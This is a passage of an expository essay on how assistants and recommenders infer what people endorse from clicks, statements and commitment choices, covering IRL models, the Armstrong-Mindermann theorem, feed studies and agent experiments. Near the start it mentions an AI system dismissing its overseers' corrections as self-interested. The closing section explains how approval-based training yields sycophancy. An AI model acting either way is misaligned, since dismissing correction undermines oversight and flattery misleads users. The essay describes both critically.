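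Russell's other reason is that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. If a student works harder because she admires a better one, a tutor that ignored the comparison would miss what motivates her. This favours giving such interests a reduced weight rather than none, which brings back Dai's problem of how to choose the weight.

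None of these replies works well for an office interest. The manager who defends her headcount wishes nobody ill, so Harsanyi's rule gives no reason to ignore her, and she may be right that the company needs her team. A second hierarchy won't restore the powers she would lose. An assistant that works for her can help her make an honest case. One that works for her employer should bear in mind that she has a stake in the answer and look for evidence from people who don't. The same caution becomes dangerous when an AI system applies it to the people who oversee it, because the system could then dismiss any correction as self-interested.

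## How a machine could infer the gap

An assistant has to estimate what a person would endorse from a record of their clicks and requests. Nobody can observe an endorsed preference directly, so the assistant treats it as a hidden quantity and calculates which values of it would make the record likely. Computer scientists call this reward inference. When the record contains only behaviour, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high score.

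### One hidden preference and two records

Published models each cover part of the gap, and one can combine their parts as follows. Let u(i) be the endorsed utility of option i. The formula for choices is the logit formula for noisy choice, with two additions for things that move people whether or not they endorse them:

P(chooses i) ∝ exp{σ[u(i) + a × t(i) + w × r(i)]}

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Here t(i) is how tempting the option is at that moment, r(i) is how it affects the person's rank, and a and w are the weights this person gives to temptation and rank. As before, σ measures how consistent the choices are.

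Reports get a formula of their own:

P(says i) ∝ exp{κ[u(i) + b × d(i)]}

Here d(i) is how good the option sounds to the listener, b is how much the person cares about how it sounds, and κ is how precisely they can put what they want into words. A separate formula makes sense because stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while context and trade-offs constrain behaviour (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025, *Alignment Revisited*). Only u appears in both formulas.

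Bayes' rule then combines the two records:

P(u, a, w, b, σ, κ | choices, reports) ∝ P(choices | u, a, w, σ) × P(reports | u, b, κ) × P(u, a, w, b, σ, κ)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the assistant assumed before it had any data. When we multiply the other two, we assume that once we know the hidden quantities, a person's words don't help us further predict their choices. This assumption fails when a man reads the serious story because he has just told his wife he would. The rank term is outside u, but a designer who thinks some interest in rank deserves to count can move that part into u.

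A numerical example with the man and his news app shows what the model can and can't do. The example leaves out rank, sets σ and κ to 1, and measures everything as gossip minus serious news. Suppose he opens gossip 73 per cent of the time. The logit formula then gives U + T = 1, where U is the endorsed advantage of gossip and T is its extra temptation. If he picks serious news 73 per cent of the time when the app asks him, then U − D = −1, where D is how much more respectable serious news sounds. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives T + D = 2.

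The data therefore show how large the gap is but not what causes it. If temptation explains the whole gap, T is 2 and U is −1, so he endorses serious news. If respectability explains it all, D is 2 and U is 1, so he endorses gossip.

To split the total, the assistant needs observations in which T or D changes but U doesn't. One example is the private choice made the night before, which should bring both T and D close to zero. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses repeated games to estimate their preferences and flaws such as shallow planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. It then compares the result with fifteen sets of one-off choices, where these flaws can't affect the choice because there is no next round.

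*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model with the same structure. One set of hidden traits drives both what people say they would do and what they do, but through two different functions, so the answers can be biased. In one example, job-seekers say how likely they would be to accept various jobs. The level of their answers may not be informative, but the pattern is, because someone who answers 90 per cent every time differs from someone who answers 90 per cent when the pay is high and 10 per cent otherwise, even if both exaggerate.

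Méango and colleagues tried this on an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years, depending on their health. The answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people had done by 2018 were smaller, and estimates that combined both sources were close to the smaller ones. However, the method aims to predict what people will do, so an assistant that used it unchanged might predict the man's clicks very well without identifying which ones he was glad of.

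### Reading temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built the half of the model that deals with choices in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. This discounting leads to changes of plan and has much the same effect as present bias.

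Each restaurant has one payoff on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut brings 10 and then −8, a meal at the vegetarian café brings 2 and then 6, and k is 1. A woman starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. From there the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café is worth 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.19, so she sets off for the café. When she passes the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.17, so she goes in. If she is sophisticated about her own temptation, she will foresee this and take a longer street that avoids the shop.

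The program runs this reasoning backwards. It goes through many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walk, and weights them accordingly. A walk towards the café that ends in the doughnut shop suggests a naive person who values the café more, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. A model that assumes people are consistent can only treat the first half of the walk as noise.

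In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two walks and took the long way round to the café on the third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought she did. Both figures are close to 50 per cent, so choosing doughnuts twice as often doesn't settle what she prefers. A model that doesn't allow for changes of plan infers that she prefers doughnuts.

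Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain single walks. Judges who had seen the person go straight to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for why the person ended up with a doughnut. Judges who knew nothing about the person more often suggested a plain preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop. An assistant would need a similar history before blaming temptation. Agreement with human judges is a limited test of an assistant's inferences because people misjudge one another. Evans and colleagues call for other standards.

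### Two reward functions in one person

Another approach gives each person two reward functions, one impulsive and one reflective. In the version by Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, resisting an impulse takes effort. If r₁ is the impulsive reward, r₂ the reflective one, and a* the option that impulse favours, the person chooses the option a with the highest value of

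r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

ψ (psi) is the cost of self-control. If a doughnut scores 1 on impulse and −1 on reflection, and a kale smoothie scores 0 and 1, the doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person drinks the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, both rewards shrink, but the impulsive one shrinks more. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations, 0.6 for impulse and 0.99 for reflection, the limit rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

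Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid with one doughnut and one smoothie, and recorded 50 walks from every starting square. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a single consistent reward function, inferred that they liked doughnuts, because those who started next to the doughnut ate it. An assistant relying on this result would offer them a doughnut when they would be better off with nothing. In the correct two-part model, only the impulsive reward favoured doughnuts. But a two-part model can also make the standard method's mistake, as one version did when it wrongly assumed that the impulsive side fails to anticipate later self-control.

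The model also can't show that the reflective reward matches what is good for the person. Peysakhovich notes that we have to assume this to judge whether an intervention helps. In the joint model, this means setting u equal to r₂, which would favour Huckleberry Finn's principles over his sympathy for Jim.

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating irrational people as if their errors were merely random damaged inference about what they want far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead takes a small reward nearby because he can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes he saw both will conclude that he values the small reward nearly as much.

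Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They prove that, under a condition on how choices respond to values, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to prefer vanilla. It fails in some simple navigation problems, but where it holds, a more accurate model of behaviour leads to more accurate inference. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values, but their proof places the error on exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice. Both results assume that a correct model would identify the person's values.

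### When longer sessions make people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the two-part idea to a feed. The company in the paper's model wants only to make its users happy, but all it can see is how long they stay.

A user sees items one after another. While she is interested, each item gives her an average value of v, and she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. Each item also triggers her impulsive side with probability p, in which case she moves on to the next item whether or not she is still interested.

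The expected number of items she wants, L, follows from a short argument. She views one item, and with probability q she is back where she started, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). Once her interest has gone, she continues only while she is hooked. The expected number of unwanted items, M, satisfies M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). Each wanted item brings her v − W, and each unwanted one costs her W. Therefore

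expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9, and suppose the company makes its items more and more gripping:

| Impulsive share p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

If the company judged by session length, it would count each row as an improvement on the one before. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user foresees how a visit will go and stays away if she expects to lose by it, so in the last row her utility and session length would both be zero. She would view 19 items only if she never got to decide, for example because a friend sent her a link, or if she underestimated how easily the feed would hook her. For a user with foresight, engagement peaks at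 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to her. If the company pushes any further, she will suddenly quit after months of growth in her session length.

A session of 15 items could also benefit her. If p stays at 0.5 and q is 13/14 because the items hold her interest for longer, she wants 14 of the 15 and her net utility is 6. The length of the session doesn't distinguish this case from the one in which she gains nothing.

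Gripping items may also be better ones, so making the feed as dull as possible isn't the best choice either. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Net utility is then 5 when no items hook her and 6 when half of them do, and 6 is the highest the company can achieve.

To find out which case it is in, the company could ask users how long they want to stay. If they say 10 items but view 15, the formula for unwanted items gives a p of 5/6. The company could also check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or offer optional break reminders. If more users turn the reminders on as the feed becomes more engaging, the extra time is probably unwanted. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of what a feature does to people, which the data alone can't supply.

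### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

All these models start by assuming what form irrationality takes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a way of behaving. They then give the observer a complete account π of what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real observer could have. The observer must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

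Every reward function R is compatible with a person's behaviour π, because a planner p that produces π no matter which reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out nothing about their values.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that rejecting contrived planners like this one in favour of simpler explanations doesn't help, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair gives the person exactly the opposite values, yet it fits the behaviour equally well, and its program is hardly any longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

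There are also absurd explanations that are simpler than the true one. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows π. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that any sensible account of a person is longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a machine that chose the simplest explanation would choose one of the absurd ones.

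The man who clicks on gossip in the news app may love gossip and be good at choosing what he likes. He may want serious news but always choose what he wants least. Or he may want nothing and click out of habit. We dismiss the second explanation immediately, even though it fits his clicks as well as the others do.

One of their examples makes the reversal less far-fetched. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are good. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites in this game, but both lead her to call. Following her reasoning would tell us which aim she had only if we already knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

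Knowing how a person errs still leaves some doubt about what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't provide enough information to identify the best course of action, even if the observer knows the discounting rule. What "best" means can also be unclear, because such people may rank the same plan differently once they have started on it.

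### Assumptions, words and blockers

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what counts as roughly rational. Even a weak assumption can be very useful. For example, if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the possibility that someone always picks what they want least.

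This is a good reply to the theorem, and all the models above depend on it. Evans and colleagues assume that errors come from false beliefs, discounting or noise, while Peysakhovich, like Kleinberg and colleagues, assumes that the reflective side is right. But not everyone shares such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An assistant's estimate of what a user wants will therefore depend partly on whose idea of rationality its designers built in.

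Stated preferences are the obvious second source, but strictly they don't escape the theorem. Talking is also behaviour, so a complete account of what the man would do includes how he would answer every question, and that account also fits someone who always says the opposite of what he wants. What people say helps only if we assume that it tends to be true, or at least that it differs from the truth by a limited amount. We make this kind of assumption whenever we ask a friend what he would like for dinner. In the earlier example, U = D − 1. If the assistant has good reason to think that D, the pull of respectability, is no more than 0.5, then U is at most −0.5, and the man endorses serious news.

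Choices of commitment devices are a third source, and they are useful because they are choices about choices. Suppose the man's phone offers a blocker that hides gossip after nine in the evening. Before he responds, the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to his being tempted by gossip that he doesn't endorse. It estimates that he would turn the blocker on with probability 0.6 if so, and 0.1 if not. He turns it on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is tempted is now

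(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

If he leaves it off, the probability falls to 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31.

The result depends on the two estimates. If untempted people often try out new features, and would turn the blocker on with probability 0.3, the answer drops from 0.86 to 0.67. Declining the blocker is weaker evidence against temptation than it seems, because a naive person sees no need for it. Peysakhovich's model adds another reason. Suppose a person can pay today to have a smoothie available tomorrow alongside the doughnut. If ψ is above 2, he would eat the doughnut anyway, so he won't pay. People with the strongest temptations may therefore turn down devices that only add a good option, and an assistant would learn more by offering one that removes the bad option.

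### Users who know that the system is watching

The models so far treat a click as a symptom of what the user wants. A user who knows the app learns from his clicks may also use them to teach it. He might skip a gossip story he would have enjoyed so that the app shows him fewer.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the trouble. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open an item, but the impulsive side decides how long to stay. The algorithm wants long stays, so it prefers to show gossip. Let serious news be worth 10 to the man and gossip 8, and suppose that so many other users like gossip that the algorithm will show it to him unless he refuses it. If γ is his discount factor per item, opening gossip for ever is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting serious news from then on is worth 10γ/(1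 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of items a user takes into account. The horizon has to exceed

(value of serious news) / (value of serious news − value of gossip) = 10/2 = 5

A man who looks ahead fewer than five items will open the gossip, and the algorithm will keep showing it. If gossip were worth 9 to him, he would have to look ahead more than ten items to skip it. The closer the two options are in value, the more patience he needs to get the better one.

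A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers his payoff by 1 and he spends twice as long on gossip as on serious news. By Shirali's formula, the horizon he needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because he can send the message without giving up gossip altogether.

This creates a problem for the joint model. Skipping gossip would normally lower the estimate of how much he likes it, but he likes it nearly as much as serious news and is skipping it on purpose. The formula for choices would need another term for the effect he expects his click to have. The formula for reports would need a similar term, since a user who thinks the app discounts his words may exaggerate them. Shirali's model doesn't solve this, because it assumes the algorithm is given each type of user's behaviour in advance. Users can also have different aims at different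 times. In one of Shirali's examples, someone who wants calm music while working would like to hear a favourite singer later, so an app fitted too closely to the working hours would choose the wrong music for the evening.

### Gaps that depend on how one asks

How a researcher asks about preferences can create a gap or hide one. The clearest demonstration comes from language models, which can answer the same questions under different rules. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then ranked the same values by what each model chose in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

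Mahajan and colleagues tested the same models each time and changed only which answers they could give. When the models had to pick one of two options throughout, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When the models could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

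The explanation is that the researchers left out neutral answers. In the abstract comparisons, this removed weak preferences and kept firm ones. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Someone who saw only the first test would report a large gap for Llama, while someone who saw only the second would report a small one. The joint model has the same weakness, because its formulas always produce a ranking. It should include "no preference" as an answer that becomes more likely as two options get closer in utility. Mahajan and colleagues also recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

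*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data on 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who put a high priority on a quality favoured responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour responses that scored higher on a measure of that quality calculated from the text. An assistant that used only the text-based measure would find a gap between what people said and how they rated responses, and might decide that a user who asks for facts doesn't mean it.

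Concrete requests were more informative than general priorities. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. An app would probably learn more from a request for "fewer stories about divorces" than from one for "more serious news".

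Chen and colleagues also found that a short record reveals little about an individual. People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they cared about length, but the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone together. The joint model has at least six unknowns for each person, and several are harder to detect than a taste for short answers. For a new user, its estimates would come mostly from its prior, so they would describe people in general more than that user.

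## What systems learn from choices and from words: the experiments

### Letting an agent choose between gambles

Someone who hands a decision to an AI agent can show it their past choices or tell it what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two using lotteries for money. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them from similar pairs. Participants had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with an agent's predictions.

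The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other received the written instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

The agent given the past choices matched 74 per cent of the person's later choices, and the agent given the instructions matched 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes to less than half a question out of 13. An agent given no information about the person matched 65 per cent, so the instructions added six percentage points and the past choices added nine.

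An agent shown just two choices between lotteries of similar value did as well as one given the instructions, and so did an agent shown two choices from a set designed to bring out a common inconsistency. In the easy pairs, one lottery was usually much better than the other, so the answers revealed little about anyone's taste for risk. An agent shown two of those choices matched only 68 per cent. Hard questions are therefore more useful when a designer can ask a new user only a few.

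People seem to have done worse with instructions because they found it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these matched 73 per cent, so a written description can hold about as much useful information as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. But Claude was working from the choices, so the result doesn't show that people could have written the same thing unaided. When GPT-5.4 wrote and followed the instructions, it matched 71 per cent, no better than when it followed people's own.

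The gap was widest among people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change her preference under the theory. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show up in their choices.

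Alternatively, the reversals may be mistakes. The woman may write "take the higher average payment" and mean it, then find a guaranteed prize hard to resist. An agent that copied her reversals would then score higher than one that followed her instruction. Because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what people later chose, their experiment can't show which agent better served what people would endorse on reflection. They acknowledge that the comparison would be harder to interpret if present bias or social desirability made people's words differ from their choices. Neither seems likely to matter much for lotteries, so the result mainly concerns people who know what they like but can't describe it.

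The participants also chose which of the two agents to rely on. The agent given past choices was more accurate for 46 per cent of them and the agent given instructions for 28 per cent, while the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came from wrong expectations. A setting that lets users choose between "do as I say" and "do as I do" would therefore be a weak safeguard, at least until users have seen how each performs.

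Models also differ in how they handle a conflict between a user's choices and their instructions. When an agent had both, and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang link this to differences in how the companies train their models, though two models are too few to establish that. Users who switch from one model to the other probably don't realise that they are changing how much their instructions count.

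### When words predict well

Text does better in research on recommendations. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions from written profiles of users' tastes with those from collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the records of people with similar histories. Predictions from the profiles were far better for users with little history and remained competitive as the histories grew. Combining the two methods worked best. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had already reported that when people had liked only a few items, a language model given only a description of their tastes could compete with methods based on those items.

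This contradicts Ellis and Huang less than it might seem to. Collaborative filtering needs a fair number of choices from a new user to find similar users, whereas Claude could interpret two lottery choices using what it had already learned about how people handle risk. The two comparisons therefore tested words against quite different ways of using choices. Tastes also vary in how easy they are to describe. Most people who like slow Scandinavian thrillers can say so, but few people can say how they feel about a 20 per cent chance of $40.

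People can be even better at predicting their reaction to a particular item. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts correlated at 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger ones that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the forecasts to all the information available to the recommenders cut the average squared error by 26 per cent. Members may know things that aren't in the site's records, such as that they disliked the trailer or that a friend with similar taste loved the film.

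However, the recommenders did at least as well as members' own forecasts on old films that many people had rated. They were also about as good at ranking a single member's films. The member's forecasts put 72 per cent of pairs in the right order and the trained recommenders 64 to 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A member's forecasts for other films could not replace a forecast for the film in question. The site would therefore have to keep asking members for forecasts, which is a serious obstacle because they ignored 98.8 per cent of its three million requests.

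Chen and colleagues could also check forecasts only for films that people went on to rate, and people mostly watch what they expect to like. If a member wrongly expected to hate a film and avoided it, the data missed that error. Ratings are themselves self-reports, so a man who thinks he ought to admire a silent classic may forecast five stars and then give it five stars even though it bored him.

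People could also use words to correct a model that has learned from choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a program learned people's preferences from their choices and described them in ordinary language. One dimension of preference, for example, ran from actions that involve public exposure to actions that protect personal boundaries. A person can then read and edit the description. People who struggle to write good instructions from scratch may still be able to spot what is wrong with a draft.

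### When people gain by misleading

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed a game in which players, unlike the people in those experiments, had much to gain by misdescribing their preferences. Forty-two people from a Chinese university played six rounds with each of five chatbots. In every round the two sides could talk before each decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned 2 points. If only one did, the other earned 3 and the cooperator got nothing, and if neither did, both got nothing. A player could therefore gain by promising to cooperate, persuading the chatbot to do so, and then breaking the promise. When players said what they would do, they promised cooperation 96 per cent of the time, and they broke 28 per cent of those promises.

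Eight language models then predicted each decision. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability of cooperation to a round in which the player cooperated than to one in which they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.80 using the players' earlier decisions, 0.70 using the conversations and 0.79 using both, so adding the conversations to the earlier decisions did not detectably improve the predictions.

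Seeing the current conversation changed which rounds the models got wrong. It raised accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent when players kept their word, and cut it from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it. The models relied too heavily on what players said. When players announced a decision they hadn't yet made in that game, they followed through 40 per cent of the time, but the models predicted 69 per cent on average. Players also cooperated in 71 per cent of rounds with a chatbot prompted to be agreeable and 55 per cent with one prompted to be extraverted, but the models predicted almost the same rate for both.

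The game had few players. The models were fairly small and had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may be harder to fool. Most people have no reason to lie to their own assistant about what they want to read. But an employee whose assistant reports to his manager, or a customer haggling with a shop's chatbot, is in a situation more like this game.

### Feeds that follow clicks

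Social media companies have relied heavily on choices. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this can lead to the same mistake as a party host makes by refilling a bowl of chips because a guest keeps emptying it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this mistake on Twitter (now X).

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they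 wanted to see others like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those tweets were much angrier (0.75), and the algorithm's selection was more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). Reading it left people feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17).

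Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves revealed preferences but not stated ones, especially about politics. This is plausible, but the two kinds of preference were measured in different people. The 806 participants reported what they wanted to see, while the data on time spent came from Twitter's earlier tests. A user might stay longer for the football and put up with the politics, so her time on the site is little evidence that she chooses political tweets she doesn't want.

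The researchers also built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person said they most wanted from the pool of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. People who say they want less hostility may mostly want less hostility toward their own side.

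A feed based on what people say need not have that effect. The algorithm had picked half the tweets in the pool, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without people seeing more from their own side. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison with recent tweets probably understates the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

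*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) also compared what people said they wanted with what they engaged with, though in a far smaller study. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave reliable sources significantly more coins but didn't engage with them more.

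Only people who showed a gap could go on to the main study, and the test for one was lenient. A participant had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that type of post no more than one coin. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so one coin is almost an equal share and is weak evidence that a person wants to avoid that type of post.

The 20 people in the main study arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, either a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues hoped that designing for somebody else would reduce the temptation to look good. Most of the feeds put trustworthy sources near the top, and on average they resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orderings did. Participants found their feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking, but they had just made those feeds themselves.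 The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, which made it a poor substitute for a real platform's personalised ranking.

The two studies differ on whether ranking posts by what people say they want narrows the political views they see. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study had about the same mix of political views as the engagement ranking, whereas the ones that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had fewer posts from the other side. The tasks may explain this, since variety is easier to recommend to somebody else than to choose for yourself. Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for an imaginary reader from a deliberately balanced set of posts. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted for themselves, and some of the tweets insulted the participants' own side.

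### Asking for a better feed

A request for "serious news" is vague, but an interviewer may be able to find out what the person means. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and qualities such as tone. The others read advice to consider the same things and wrote a second description by themselves. The researchers built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and each person compared their two feeds.

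After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the one from their first description and 23 per cent had no preference. The interview also reduced the share of posts people disliked from 28 to 22 per cent. In the group that had only the advice, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent the old one, and 37 per cent neither. This comparison matters because everyone wrote their first description without help, and their second description might have been better simply because of practice.

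Some of the improvement came from basic questions. One person had asked for news about "my community" without saying where it was, and the interviewer learned that it was northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which leagues they followed. But some people found the new feed repetitive, and one *Star Wars* fan received unrelated posts, which can happen when extra conditions rule out most posts about *Star Wars*.

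The study shows that asking questions can improve on a poor description. It doesn't show that what people say is a better guide than what they click, because the participants never saw a feed ranked by engagement and judged the posts in one sitting instead of using the feed for a week. The man who wants serious news might prefer the interviewer's feed in this kind of test and still look for gossip on Thursday night.

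The interview may also have changed what people wanted. People who had been interviewed rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them more demanding. They may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the interviewer's examples may have given them new standards, and the ratings fit both explanations.

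### Chatbots that learn from approval

Developers of chat assistants often learn from approval. They show people two answers and ask which is better, or count how often users press a thumbs-up button. Approval is partly a choice and partly a statement, and people usually give it right after reading the answer, before they know how the advice turns out. *From Weights to Words* notes that the usual training methods use the same logit formula that economists use for noisy choices. A program scores each answer to fit people's comparisons, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

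This can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a man asks whether he was in the right in a quarrel with his sister. An honest answer would be worth 2 to him and a flattering one 1.5, but the flattering one gets a bonus of 1 because it is nicer to read. It therefore scores 2.5, and the share of people who prefer it is

e^2.5 / (e^2 + e^2.5) ≈ 62 per cent

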